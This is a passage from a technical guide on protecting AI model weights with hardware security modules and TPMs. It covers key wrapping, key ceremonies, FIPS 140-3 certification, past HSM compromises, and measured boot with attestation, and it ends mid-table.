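In the NIST draft *Recommendation for Key Management*, Barker and Barker (2025) advise limiting each data key to a small amount of stored data, such as a single file. If each file in the example has its own key, one leaked key exposes 5 GB rather than the whole model. Separate keys don't limit the damage from a stolen login, however, because an intruder who can ask the HSM to unwrap one key can ask it to unwrap all 28.

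Barker and Barker also advise limiting how many keys depend on one wrapping key. Using a separate wrapping key for each model release is a sensible way to do this. The operator can then deny servers running release 5 access to release 6, and can destroy an old release without affecting the others. HSMs have enough room for this. Azure Cloud HSM holds up to 3,200 AES keys, and a cluster of the newer CloudHSM type holds 16,666 keys.

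To keep a key inside the HSM, the operator sets the PKCS#11 attribute CKA_SENSITIVE to true and CKA_EXTRACTABLE to false. The standard does not allow these settings to be reversed, so the operator has to plan backups before creating the wrapping key. The operator can use the manufacturer's own method of copying keys between HSMs, or back up the key in the session that creates it.

### Approval by several people

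Many HSMs can require several people to approve an operation. Thales calls this "MofN", meaning that any M of N authorised people must take part, and offers it with physical login tokens.

Requiring several people to approve every unwrap would be impractical, because a server that restarts overnight would have to wait for them. The operator can instead give the servers a login that can only unwrap data keys, and require several people to approve creating or deleting wrapping keys, changing permissions, updating firmware and restoring backups.

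Requiring group approval prevents an insider acting alone from granting themselves access to the wrapping key or copying it to another device. But it doesn't stop an intruder on a serving machine, who can use the machine's own login.

### Backup and rotation

The encrypted shards and wrapped keys need only ordinary backups. The wrapping key is harder to back up, because an unencrypted copy on a disk would defeat the purpose of the HSM. But losing the key would make every stored copy of the weights unreadable. The operator could recover the current release from the memory of the machines running it, but would lose the archived releases.

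CalyxOS (2026), a project that makes a version of Android, faced the same problem with the keys that sign its software. It keeps a wrapping key in two small HSMs, one of them a spare, and has also split the key into five shares, any three of which can restore it.

The splitting method, Shamir's secret sharing, dates from 1979. For a three-of-five split, a program picks a random parabola that crosses the vertical axis at a height equal to the key, then gives each of five people a different point elsewhere on the curve. Any three of them can calculate where the curve crosses the axis, because three points determine a parabola. Two people learn nothing about the key, since parabolas through their points can cross the axis at any height. Real systems use whole-number arithmetic that wraps around, which makes this exact. The group can lose two shares without losing the key, but three holders acting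 together can steal it.

Splitting a key into shares is different from requiring several people to approve an operation in an HSM. The approvers never see the key, but combining shares rebuilds it, often in the memory of an ordinary computer. The operator should therefore combine shares only in an emergency or a planned test, and on a machine with no network connection.

To rotate the wrapping key, or replace it with a new one, the HSM decrypts the 28 data keys and encrypts them again under the new key. This changes 1,120 bytes and leaves the 140 GB of encrypted weights unchanged. Rotating a data key requires encrypting its shard again, which the operator should do whenever that key may have leaked.

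Barker and Barker suggest retiring a key that protects stored keys from wrapping after it has wrapped a certain number of them, rather than on the fixed dates that security policies often require. They would keep it available for unwrapping as long as anyone needs the old data. Creating a new wrapping key for each release satisfies this without scheduled rotation. When an employee leaves, changing logins and approval tokens matters more than rotating a key that the employee could never export.

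### What revoking or destroying a key does

To revoke a wrapping key, the operator configures the HSM to reject requests to use it. Any server that restarts after that cannot load the model. The operator can reverse this, so it is a good first response to a suspected break-in.

Destroying the wrapping key makes the shards permanently unreadable, because nobody can then decrypt the data keys needed to read them. The same is true of copies that the operator cannot reach, such as a lost backup or encrypted files on a thief's disk.

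Destroying the wrapping key makes the weights unreadable only if every copy of the key is gone. In a setup like CalyxOS's, the operator would have to erase both HSMs, at least three of the five shares, and any backup of a whole HSM. Cloud services add a delay. On Azure Managed HSM, deleting a key at first only "soft-deletes" it, and the key stays recoverable until the service purges it. A data key left in a server's memory or a crash report would still decrypt its shard.

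Neither action affects a model that a server has already decrypted, because the server no longer needs the HSM to run it. To withdraw the model, the operator has to stop all 200 machines and clear their memory. Any decrypted copy a thief has already taken stays usable.

This makes revocation weaker for a model than for signing software. CalyxOS notes that if an attacker takes over a computer that signs through an HSM, cutting off its access to the HSM stops further signatures, and the owner doesn't have to replace the key. An attacker who takes over a serving machine can get all 28 data keys in a fraction of a second, and no one can take them back. The operator should then re-encrypt every shard under new data keys, which protects copies made from then on but not those the attacker has already taken.

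### The key ceremony

A key ceremony is a scripted session, with witnesses, in which people create an important key and its backups. Its purpose is to make sure that nobody, including the participants, can secretly keep a copy. CalyxOS's ceremony produced what the operator in the example needs, a wrapping key in two HSMs and a set of shares. It went as follows:

1. The team wrote scripts for the session and had Trail of Bits, a security company, review them.
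2. Immediately beforehand, they bought a computer from a randomly chosen shop, so that no attacker could have tampered with it in advance. They kept it offline throughout.
3. They computed the SHA-256 hash of the DVD that held the scripts and the operating system. The person at the keyboard read it aloud while everyone checked it.
4. They started the computer from a flash drive with Tails, an operating system that runs temporarily without being installed.
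5. They reset both HSMs, which were the YubiHSM 2 model, to factory settings and switched on logging.
6. A script created separate login keys for a signing operator, an administrator and an auditor.
7. The script had the HSM create the wrapping key, split it into five shares and loaded it into both HSMs.
8. The script encrypted each share and login key to public keys chosen in advance, so that only the intended holder could read it.

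The riskiest step was splitting the wrapping key. The YubiHSM 2 cannot split a key itself, and even the manufacturer's setup program briefly holds the key in the computer's memory. The offline computer was meant to contain that risk. An operator can avoid the risk by using an HSM that copies keys directly to a backup device, as Thales's HSMs do.

Trail of Bits' *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026) lists three findings from a week-long outside review of the scripts in January. The most serious, rated medium, was that the scripts did not check the factory reset thoroughly enough to rule out rogue administrator keys. If someone had planted such a key earlier and the reset had failed, that person might have kept control of the HSM after a ceremony that appeared to succeed. A good script therefore lists everything on the device after the reset and stops if it finds anything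 unexpected.

The other two findings were minor. The password for the signing login had less than 80 bits of randomness, and some keys had permissions they did not need.

Ceremonies can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. CCAT's *Lessons learned* (2026) describes the first ceremony at an astronomical observatory, held on 29 April. The team planned to leave two HSMs plugged in together, but some commands use whichever device the computer detects first, so the operator could have set up the wrong one. The team now plugs in one HSM at a time and compares its serial number with a paper record. Under the CCAT script, they stop if the number is missing or different, or if two devices appear. Regrouping the steps also cut device swaps from seven to two.

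The observatory had also planned to read everything aloud for the witness, but the team realised that phones in the room might pick up the passwords, so they now read out only the serial numbers. Typing errors are also a risk, because three wrong user passwords lock their HSM and fifteen wrong administrator passwords destroy it.

To detect misuse of the key after the ceremony, CalyxOS makes the HSM log every operation and stop working when the log is full. The log of a YubiHSM 2 holds only 62 entries. In the example, two server starts would need 56 unwraps, and a third would stop the HSM unless a program had copied the log elsewhere and cleared it. The log also contains little detail and is unsigned, so CalyxOS has to keep the signed files to investigate an incident.

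### Testing the setup

The operator should run these tests before the HSM protects a real model, and repeat the relevant ones after any change to its firmware, permissions or staff.

To check that the wrapping key can't be exported, a tester logs in first as a server and then as an administrator. Each time, the tester asks the HSM for the key in plain form and then for a copy wrapped under another key. All four attempts should fail and appear in the log. The tester should also create a throwaway key that allows export and check that the same commands succeed on it. Otherwise, a mistyped command could explain the failures.

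To test the approval rule, the tester tries to delete a throwaway wrapping key with one approver missing. If the rule requires three people, the deletion should fail with only two, even if they use three tokens. Two people can use three tokens only if someone has been careless with theirs, so the tester should also check where each token is.

To test recovery, the team restores the wrapping key to a blank HSM from the backup alone. If the backup is split into shares, they first try with two, which should fail, and then with three. They then unwrap all 28 data keys, decrypt every shard and compare the hashes with those of the original release. They should time the whole process, because an operator that lost its HSMs could not restart a server until recovery was complete.

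A few shorter tests cover the remaining steps:

- Change one bit of an encrypted shard and try to load it. The server should reject the file.
- Swap two shards together with their wrapped keys. The server should reject both.
- Start all 200 servers at once, and measure how long logins and unwrapping take.
- Revoke the wrapping key, then restart one server and leave another running. The restarted server should fail to load the model, while the other carries on answering customers.

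## Choosing an HSM: certificates and known failures

A buyer can test whether an HSM refuses to export a key, but cannot easily test whether its casing withstands a drill or its firmware has bugs. For those properties, most buyers rely on a certificate under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic hardware and software. The certificate rules out many weak products, but in 2019 two researchers extracted every secret from a certified HSM, so a buyer also needs to know how these devices have failed.

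### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

NIST runs the certification programme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. An accredited independent laboratory tests each product, which the standard calls a module, and the two agencies review the results. They have certified more than 5,000 modules, according to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*. US federal agencies must use certified cryptography, and NIST regards data encrypted with anything else as unprotected. An AI company may have no such obligation, but a certificate is still the easiest independent evidence to get.

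The standard has four levels, each adding requirements to the one below. The table is based on summaries from the testing laboratory atsec (2019) and Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*.

| Level | Physical protection | Logins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components | Separate roles |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque cover | By role, such as "administrator" |
| 3 | Tamper response for covers and doors, and a strong enclosure or coating | By individual identity |
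| 4 | Tamper response for the whole enclosure, and protection against environmental attacks | By more than one factor, such as a card and a password |

Tamper evidence means opening the device leaves visible traces, such as a torn seal, which helps only if someone inspects the device. Tamper response means sensors detect the opening and the device immediately erases its unencrypted keys. At Level 3, the sensors must cover the doors and removable covers. AMD's *Physical Security* explains that Level 4 extends detection to the entire enclosure, so drilling through a side wall should also trigger it. A false alarm erases the keys too, which is another reason to keep a spare HSM and a tested backup.

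Environmental protection defends against attackers who heat or cool the device or change its voltage. Chips make errors outside their normal operating range, and an error during a calculation can reveal part of a key. At Level 3, the manufacturer can either build in protection or have a laboratory confirm through testing that extreme temperatures and voltages do not compromise the device. Level 4 requires built-in protection and defences against faults that an attacker induces.

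A Level 3 HSM in a locked room is a reasonable choice for the first company in the example, which worries mainly about its own staff. At Level 2, the company would depend on someone noticing a broken seal, and the log might record only that "an administrator" changed a setting. The second company has more reason to pay for Level 4, because a state's agents may have the time and tools to cut through a casing.

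### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers one module, at stated versions and in a stated configuration. If the module is a card inside a larger box, the certificate may not cover the box.

Certificates also come with caveats. NIST's entry for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, lists the certificate as level 1, active, and ending on 12 November 2031. The certificate applies only when the module is used in "approved mode", and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. If an HSM's certificate has the same caveat about keys, the operator has a further reason to generate the wrapping key inside the device.

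Approved mode restricts a device to algorithms and settings that NIST accepts. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) reports a sales engineer's remark that over 90 percent of one large manufacturer's certified-HSM customers turn this mode off. This is one anecdote, and some customers need algorithms that the mode forbids, but an operator who only wraps data keys with AES can leave approved mode on. The certificate also does not cover the programs that call the HSM, the people who hold its login cards, or the ceremony that created its first keys.

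Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a blog post based on a database of FIPS 140-3 records, finds that certified modules often depend on start-up code and update programs that the certificate does not cover. Several use U-Boot, an open-source program that starts small computers. Researchers at Binarly, a company that the post's author advises, recently found flaws in how U-Boot checks signed firmware. A certification record may identify a manufacturer's modified copy of U-Boot only by an internal version number, so a buyer cannot tell whether that copy has the flaws.

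Certified firmware also tends to be old. Unmitigated Risk's *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code* examined 415 certified modules and found no public record of an update since certification for 324 of them, or 78 percent. Some may have had fixes that the records do not show. But manufacturers have a reason to delay updates, since changing the code can require another certification, which a commenter on the post says costs a lot and takes a year or more.

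An operator may have to choose between certified firmware with a known flaw and repaired firmware that is not yet certified. The operator should normally install the repaired firmware unless a law or contract requires the certified version.

### FIPS 140-2 certificates since September 2026

Many HSMs in use have certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2. NIST moved all of those still active to its historical list on 21 September 2026, according to *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026). US agencies can keep using these modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones. A historical certificate does not mean that anyone has found a fault, but if NIST revokes a certificate, agencies have to stop using the module.

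Some buyers' rules are stricter. Voting systems, for example, need a "current" FIPS 140 validation. In *EAC Decision on Request for Interpretation 2026-01* (2026), the U.S. Election Assistance Commission decided that only an active certificate counts as current, although it issued separate temporary guidance for the changeover. An AI company with government customers should check how its contracts word this requirement.

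The change on 21 September did not make any HSM weaker, so an operator who already owns one need not replace it for this reason alone. Someone buying now should ask for a FIPS 140-3 certificate. The newer standard is also stricter in places. For example, Level 3 now requires individually identifiable seals, which make it harder to replace a broken seal unnoticed. Most certificates stay active for five years, but interim ones last only two.

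### Support for post-quantum algorithms

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which HSMs use for signatures and for setting up encrypted connections. NIST's main replacements are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a shared key, and ML-DSA, for signatures. NIST published its final transition plan, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), in October. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), the plan deprecates RSA and elliptic curves after 2030. The plan also lets certified products combine an old and a new method when setting up a connection.

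The connection that carries data keys from the HSM to a server is more exposed to quantum attack than the encrypted shards are. No known quantum attack makes it practical to find a 32-byte AES key, but someone could record the connection today, copy the encrypted shards, and later use a quantum computer to recover the data keys from the recording. An operator that expects its model to be worth stealing in ten years should protect these connections with ML-KEM soon. This is less urgent for an operator whose models are obsolete within two years.

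Few certified products support the post-quantum algorithms ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, counted 854 FIPS 140-3 records in December, 23 of which cover at least one of the two. Seventeen are for software and six for HSMs. Hurst's breakdown implies that all six HSMs support ML-DSA and at least five support ML-KEM.

Thales TCT (2026), the Thales business that sells to the US government, announced a Level 3 certificate for its Luna T-Series in July. These HSMs had offered the new algorithms since September 2025, so customers waited almost a year for a certified version. The certificate is for the Luna T7 module, so buyers of other Luna models need to check those models' own certificates. Crypto4A's QASM module also has a Level 3 certificate, according to The Quantum Space's *The quantum industry’s boring bits are spreading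 to security* (2026).

Announcements can make a product sound closer to certification than it is. Biometric Update's *Entrust hardware security module running PQC algorithms validated by NIST program* describes an HSM whose algorithms had passed NIST's tests while the firmware containing them was still awaiting FIPS 140-3 certification. An algorithm test shows that the device calculates correctly, but does not cover how well it protects the key.

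### Permitted commands that export a key

PKCS#11, the interface through which programs use an HSM, has commands that are safe individually but can reveal a key in combination. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Focardi and colleagues, 2010) presents Tookan, a tool that automates the search for such combinations. Tookan works out which commands a device accepts and builds a model of its behaviour. It then searches the model for a sequence that exposes a secret key, and tries that sequence on the device.

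*Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Ca’ Foscari Security Group, 2010) reports tests of 17 commercial security tokens, which are small devices such as smart cards and USB keys that use the same interface as HSMs. Nine were vulnerable, and the makers of the devices that leaked keys included Aladdin, Bull, Gemalto, RSA and Siemens. The other eight had severely restricted functions, so none of the 17 offered both security and a full set of commands.

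Some weaknesses did not require a clever combination. The Ca’ Foscari Security Group’s project page includes categories for tokens that return supposedly unextractable keys on request, which the standard forbids, and for tokens that let a program remove the restriction on extraction.

The researchers also designed a secure configuration that needs no new cryptography and built it into a software token simulator, but this did not fix the devices already on sale. The study is 16 years old and covered tokens rather than data-centre HSMs, so its failure rate is a poor guide to current products. But programs still use PKCS#11, so carelessly set key attributes remain a risk even on an HSM with no bugs.

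### The 2019 compromise of a certified HSM

Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune of the French company Ledger attacked an HSM through flaws in its firmware. The device, a SafeNet ProtectServer made by Gemalto, had a FIPS 140-2 Level 3 certificate, according to CERT-EU's *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019).

The two researchers used the manufacturer's development kit to run their own program inside a test unit and look for bugs. They found memory errors in the code that handles PKCS#11 commands. An attacker could exploit these errors without the kit by sending commands from a connected computer. According to the researchers' abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (2019), some of the attacks needed no login and could retrieve all the HSM's secrets remotely, including keys and administrator credentials.

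Another flaw, in how the HSM checked firmware signatures, let them install modified firmware with a backdoor. Gemalto patched the flaws, but the backdoor survived firmware updates, so an owner who suspected an earlier attack could not rely on the patch to remove it.

All 200 serving machines in the example can send commands to the HSM. If the HSM had flaws like these, an intruder on one machine could take the wrapping key itself. The attribute that forbids export would not help, because the HSM's firmware enforces it. The tamper sensors would not react either, because nobody would have touched the casing.

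Other manufacturers had to reassure their customers. Entrust (2019) said its nShield HSMs were not vulnerable to the attacks, partly because they load only signed programs. In 2025, researchers at Google found other weaknesses in nShield products.

### Opening an nShield without leaving evidence

The nShield units that Google examined are network-connected boxes. Each contains an ordinary computer, a circuit board that manages the case, and the actual HSM, a card that holds the keys. Google's findings concern the parts around the card.

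GCVE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes how someone with physical access could open the case without leaving evidence and take control of the board that manages it. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-59696* describes a related flaw that let such an intruder change or erase the record of tampering. Together, the two flaws could allow an intruder to hide tampering from both a physical inspection and a log review.

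Google reported further weaknesses in the same products. An intruder who already had elevated privileges could falsify tamper events, according to GCVE's *GHSA-cmhj-3c3r-rhfx* (2025). Such an intruder could also read and change the box's unencrypted disk, according to GCVE's *GHSA-9h64-8g5h-r7hm* (2025).

In response, Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) stated that the testers had reached neither the inner HSM nor its keys. It added that the attack requires time alone with the device, that customers should keep HSMs in secure rooms anyway, and that Entrust knew of no real-world cases. Entrust released a software update and installs it on new units. Versions 13.6.12 and 13.9.0 fix the flaw that leaves no evidence.

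The published vulnerability records do not contradict what Entrust says about the keys. CVE-2025-59693 has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. That score is for an attack over a network, but according to the vulnerability's description, the attacker must be physically present. An operator with a well-guarded server room can therefore treat it as less urgent than the score indicates.

Entrust's reply does not rule out a risk to model weights, because the data keys have to leave the inner card to reach a server. Someone who controls the outer computer may be able to read the keys as they pass if the server's encrypted connection ends there, but not if it ends inside the card. A software update also cannot make a seal harder to remove, so the operator still needs a locked cabinet, a camera and a separate record of who opened the door.

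### DigiNotar and the theft of a Microsoft key

DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued the certificates browsers use to check a website's identity, kept its signing keys in HSMs. In July 2011, intruders in its network used the company's systems to get certificates signed for websites they did not control. Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, counted at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google to users at around 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran.

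The intruders did not need to extract a key, because the HSMs signed what DigiNotar's systems sent them. The HSMs had no flaw to repair. The intruders had also tampered with logs, so DigiNotar could not list every certificate they had made. Browser makers stopped trusting the company altogether, and it went bankrupt that September.

Storm-0558, a hacking group, stole a Microsoft signing key. According to Unmitigated Risk, the key had leaked from an isolated signing environment into one that the group could reach. The group could then forge login tokens and get into customers' email accounts without using Microsoft's signing system. An HSM that did not export the key would have made this much harder.

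### Stealing a model's key and getting it used

An intruder can likewise either steal the wrapping key in the example, as Campana and Bédrune's method would have allowed, or use it through a serving machine's login.

| | Wrapping key stolen | Wrapping key misused |
|---|---|---|
| What the intruder can decrypt | Every shard whose data key it wraps | Only shards whose data keys the intruder has had unwrapped |
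| Traces in the HSM's log | None when the intruder uses the stolen copy | An entry for each unwrap, if logging is on |
| Effect of cutting off access to the HSM | None | Stops further unwraps |

When an HSM key protects a model, misusing the key is nearly as damaging as stealing it, because the data keys it unwraps stay usable after the intruder loses access to the HSM. Each permitted unwrap exposes one shard, so 28 expose the whole model.

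Limiting the number of unwraps would not help much, because a legitimate server also needs 28 unwraps every time it starts. A higher FIPS level would not help much either, because even a Level 4 HSM carries out a request from a valid login. After choosing a sound device, the operator should therefore put most of its effort into deciding which machines may request an unwrap and what they must prove first.

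Keeping the wrapping key in the HSM still limits the damage to one release if each release has its own wrapping key and logins. The operator can also see from the log which data keys to replace.

### Questions to put to a vendor

A buyer can check some things independently. NIST's public list shows whether a certificate is active and which product and firmware version it covers, and the buyer can compare these with the delivered unit. The vendor has to answer the rest:

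- Does the certificate cover the whole box or only a card inside it?
- Does the certified firmware include every published security fix? If not, when will a certified version with the fixes be ready?
- Which start-up and update programs does the certificate leave out, and has anyone analysed the released firmware for known flaws in them?
- Has an outside team looked for combinations of permitted commands that reveal a non-exportable key, and can we read its report?
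- Where does the encrypted connection from our servers end?
- Which events make the device erase its keys, and does this still work when it is unplugged?
- Where does the device store its tamper record, and who can alter it?
- How can we tell whether someone has modified a unit's firmware, and would you replace such a unit?
- Does the certificate cover the post-quantum algorithms in the device, or have only the algorithms passed a test?

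Test reports and dated fixes are better answers than a general assurance. Comparing version numbers alone does not show that a vendor's modified copy of the start-up code is safe.

### Signs of each failure

No single sign is reliable, because an intruder may be able to suppress it.

| Failure | Possible signs | Why they may be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted commands combined | A server's login creates, wraps or imports keys; a key has unexpected attributes | The HSM does not log the commands |
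| Firmware attack | Unexplained crashes or restarts; malformed commands; an unexpected firmware version | Modified firmware can report a false version |
| Physical access | A damaged seal or the wrong seal number; an unexplained loss of power; gaps in the tamper record | The intruder opened the case cleanly and erased the record |
| Misuse of a login | Unwraps with no matching server start; requests for an old release | The intruder waited for a real restart |

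It helps to compare the HSM's records with a source the intruder does not control. A door log or camera may show a visit that the tamper record does not. The operator can also send tamper events to a separate machine as they occur.

Misuse of a login is the easiest of the four to check by counting. If all 200 servers restart once, the HSM should log 5,600 unwraps. A total of 5,628 means something has requested an extra full set of data keys. The cause may be innocent, such as a server that crashed and started twice, but someone should find out which server it was.

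To test this, the operator can start one server and confirm that exactly 28 entries appear, then use a test login to unwrap one more key. If nobody asks about the 29th entry, the operator would probably miss a real theft as well.

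## Recording and proving a server's software with a TPM

An HSM unwraps data keys for any server with a valid login, whatever software that server is running. A TPM can provide evidence of what that software is. As a server starts, each program hashes the next one and adds the hash to the TPM's registers. The TPM can then withhold a secret unless the registers hold the expected values, or sign the values so that another machine can check them.

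### Measured boot from the first instruction to the kernel

When one of the 200 serving machines powers on, its processor first runs a small block of firmware from the manufacturer. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) requires that only the manufacturer can change this code. Nothing checks it before it runs, so if it records false hashes, the rest of the record is worthless. A typical start then goes as follows:

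1. The first block hashes the main firmware, sends the hash to the TPM and starts the firmware.
2. The main firmware hashes any start-up code supplied by plug-in cards, and then the boot loader, a small program that loads the operating system.
3. The boot loader hashes the kernel, which is the core of the operating system, along with the kernel's start-up options. Then it starts the kernel.

At each step, the program also adds an entry to an event log in ordinary memory, recording what it hashed and the result. The main processor does nearly all the hashing and usually sends the TPM only the 32-byte results, because the TPM and its connection are slow.

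Each program's hash goes into the TPM before the program runs. A malicious boot loader can record a false hash for the kernel it loads, but it can't remove its own hash, which is already in the TPM.

The TPM records different parts of the start-up in different platform configuration registers (PCRs). The table shows the most useful PCRs for a Linux server, based on the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, a list kept by Linux developers.

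| PCR | What it records | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main firmware | A firmware update |
| 1 | Hardware configuration | Replacing a processor or memory |
| 2 | Start-up code from plug-in cards | A different card, or new start-up code on it |
| 4 | Boot loader | A boot loader update |
| 5 | Layout of the disk's partitions | Adding, changing or removing a partition |
| 7 | Secure Boot settings and certificates | Switching Secure Boot on or off, or updating its certificates |
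| 11 | Kernel, if packaged as a single "unified" file | A new kernel |
| 12 | Kernel start-up options | A changed option |

Firmware developers have to keep changeable data out of these registers. The *Checklist for Platform Developers* from TianoCore, an open-source firmware project, forbids recording the clock, the fan speed or the number of past starts, because each would change the result at every start. It also forbids serial numbers, but the UAPI Group notes that PCR 1 typically contains them. The operator should therefore expect PCR 1 to differ among 200 otherwise identical servers.

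Some software in a server is missing from this record. PCR 2 covers code that an accelerator card gives the main processor at start-up, but not necessarily the firmware running on the accelerator itself. Programs that start after the kernel, including the one that serves the model, are recorded only if the operator turns on IMA, a Linux feature that uses PCR 10. The baseboard management controller, a small processor for managing the server remotely, counts as a separate platform under the specification. If an intruder uses it to replace the server's main firmware, PCR 0 changes at the next start, but if the intruder alters only the controller's own firmware, every PCR may stay the same.

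### How a register accumulates hashes

When a program "extends" a PCR with a new measurement, the TPM applies this rule:

new PCR value = hash(old PCR value joined to new measurement)

The boot registers reset to zero when the computer restarts. As Caulfield explains, extending is the only way to change them after that, so one register can summarise any number of measurements in order.

A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Replace the hash with

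h(p, m) = (31p + 17m) mod 97,

where p is the old value, m is the measurement, and "mod 97" means the remainder after dividing by 97. Suppose the firmware measures 12, the boot loader 45 and the kernel 7. The register starts at 0 and changes as follows:

- (31 × 0 + 17 × 12) mod 97 = 204 mod 97 = 10
- (31 × 10 + 17 × 45) mod 97 = 1,075 mod 97 = 8
- (31 × 8 + 17 × 7) mod 97 = 367 mod 97 = 76

If an intruder alters the boot loader so that its measurement changes from 45 to 46, the register holds 10, then 25, then 21. If the original boot loader and kernel are measured in the opposite order, it holds 10, then 41, then 96. Either change gives a final value other than 76.

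The toy function would not stop a real intruder, because anyone can reverse it. After the altered boot loader runs, the register holds 25. The intruder wants it to end at 76, as it would after an unaltered boot, and so must solve (31 × 25 + 17m) mod 97 = 76. The solution is m = 73, so the altered boot loader can report 73 as the kernel's measurement. With SHA-256, no known method of finding such a number is practical. The intruder would need to try about 2²⁵⁶ values.

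### Measured boot records and Secure Boot refuses

With Secure Boot, the firmware checks a boot loader's signature against a list of trusted public keys and refuses to start it if the check fails. Measured boot records which boot loader was started but doesn't block any.

Secure Boot alone cannot prove to another machine what a server is running. Caulfield points out that Secure Boot needs only a public key on the server, whereas such proof requires a secret signing key and somewhere safe to keep it. Secure Boot also accepts any program with a valid signature that isn't on its list of banned versions, which can include an old boot loader with a known flaw. Measured boot would show the old loader's hash.

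The operator should use both. Secure Boot stops most unapproved software without needing another machine, and the PCRs let someone else check that Secure Boot was on.

### Sealing a secret to approved software

Sealing ties a secret to particular PCR values. In the running example, a good candidate is the credential with which a serving machine logs in to the HSM. If the credential sits unprotected on the disk, an intruder can start the server from a USB stick and copy it. Sealing prevents this:

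1. An administrator starts the server with approved software and chooses which PCRs matter, for instance 0, 2, 4, 7 and 11.
2. A program gives the TPM the credential and a policy that states the required values of those registers.
3. The TPM encrypts the credential under a key that never leaves it, and returns the sealed result for storage on the disk.
4. At each later start, a program loads the sealed credential into the TPM and asks for it back.
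5. The TPM compares its current PCRs with the policy. If they match, it returns the credential. Otherwise it returns an error.

A server started from a USB stick has a different PCR 4 value, so step 5 fails. Moving the disk to another computer also fails, because that computer's TPM has a different key.

Once the TPM has released the credential, an intruder who breaks into the approved software can read it in the server's memory. A program can reduce this risk by extending one of the chosen PCRs after fetching the credential, which prevents the TPM from releasing it again until the server restarts. On Linux, PCR 11 records the kernel and is also extended at such milestones during start-up.

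### Why updates break sealed secrets

A firmware update changes PCR 0, and a new boot loader changes PCR 4. The TPM cannot distinguish an approved update from an attack, so the secret stays sealed. If an operator updated the firmware on all 200 servers at once without preparing for this, none of them could log in to the HSM afterward. These changes also cause false alarms in monitoring.

One solution is to loosen the policy before the update. The manual for systemd, the software that starts and manages most Linux systems, recommends removing the firmware from the policy before a firmware update and then remaking the policy. At the next start, a service can automatically lock the policy to the new firmware. Until then, the TPM releases the secret regardless of which firmware the server starts with, so the operator should keep that period short.

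A signed policy avoids the problem for kernels. The policy contains a public key instead of fixed PCR values, and the TPM releases the secret when the registers hold any values signed with the matching private key. A systemd tool calculates the PCR 11 value that a new kernel will produce, without starting the kernel, and signs it. The operator runs the tool once per kernel and distributes the signature with the kernel, and all 200 servers can then open their existing sealed credentials. The tool can also print the value for signing on another machine, so the private key can stay in an HSM.

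Signatures on old kernels remain valid, however, so an intruder could restart a server with an old kernel that has a known flaw, and the TPM would still release the HSM login. After a serious flaw is found, the operator should therefore change the login and seal the new one under a new signing key.

An operator may want a signed policy for the kernel and a local policy for the firmware. TPMs don't combine the two well, according to slides from a talk at FOSDEM, a conference for open-source developers. The slides describe a workaround in systemd that splits a secret and protects each part with its own policy.

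Whichever method the operator chooses, someone should be able to issue a new credential when unsealing fails for an innocent reason, such as a replaced motherboard. For a sealed disk key, this means keeping a recovery key off the server.

### Proving the software to another machine

Sealing is a local decision by one TPM. If another machine needs to know what a server is running, the TPM has to sign a statement. The operator first has to set up an identity key for this, called an attestation key:

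1. The TPM creates an attestation key, whose private half stays inside it.
2. The server sends the public half to a certificate authority, along with the manufacturer's certificate for the endorsement key, the TPM's built-in identity. In the example, the authority is a machine that the operator runs.
3. The authority encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key and ties it to the new attestation key.
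4. The TPM should decrypt the secret only if it holds that attestation key. The server returns the secret, and the authority issues a certificate for the key.

The authority should record which key belongs to which of the 200 servers. Otherwise an intruder on one server could forward a request to an uncompromised server and return that server's answer.

A verifier, meaning the machine that checks servers, can then ask for a quote at any time:

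1. The verifier sends the server a fresh random number and a list of PCRs.
2. The TPM hashes the values of those PCRs and signs the result together with the random number, using the attestation key.
3. The server returns this quote and its event log.
4. The verifier checks the key's certificate, the signature and the random number. A quote recorded yesterday contains a different number, so an intruder can't reuse it.
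5. The verifier replays the log, which means starting from zero and extending each logged measurement in turn. The results have to match the quoted PCRs.
6. The verifier compares each measurement in the log with its reference values, the list of approved measurements.

The toy case shows why the verifier needs steps 5 and 6. With the altered boot loader, the TPM signs 21. If the intruder sends the old log (12, 45, 7), the replay gives 76 and step 5 fails. If the intruder sends the true log (12, 46, 7), the replay gives 21, but 46 is not on the approved list and step 6 fails. The server can therefore keep the log in unprotected memory, because after any change to the log, the replay would no longer match the signed value.

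Computer makers can supply some reference values. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Reference Integrity Manifest Specification* (2024) defines a file format for them. The operator can produce the rest by measuring a clean server or hashing its own kernels.

Bugs in the verifier's own software could be exploited, since it has to process a log that may come from an intruder. Cybersecurity Help's *Input validation error in go-attestation* (2026) describes one in a Google library for checking quotes. A specially made event log could corrupt how the library determines which measurements to trust. The flaw is rated medium and has no public attack code, but the operator should keep the verifier as up to date as the servers.

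A valid quote shows what the server had loaded by the time the TPM signed the quote. The verifier decides separately what to do with it, such as whether to allow access to the model's key.

### What the operator has to trust in each kind of TPM

Discrete, firmware and virtual TPMs accept the same commands, so their quotes look much the same, but they differ in who could falsify a quote.

| Kind | What the operator has to trust | Main weak point |
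|---|---|---|
| Discrete | The chip's maker, and everyone who can open the server | The wires between the chip and the processor |
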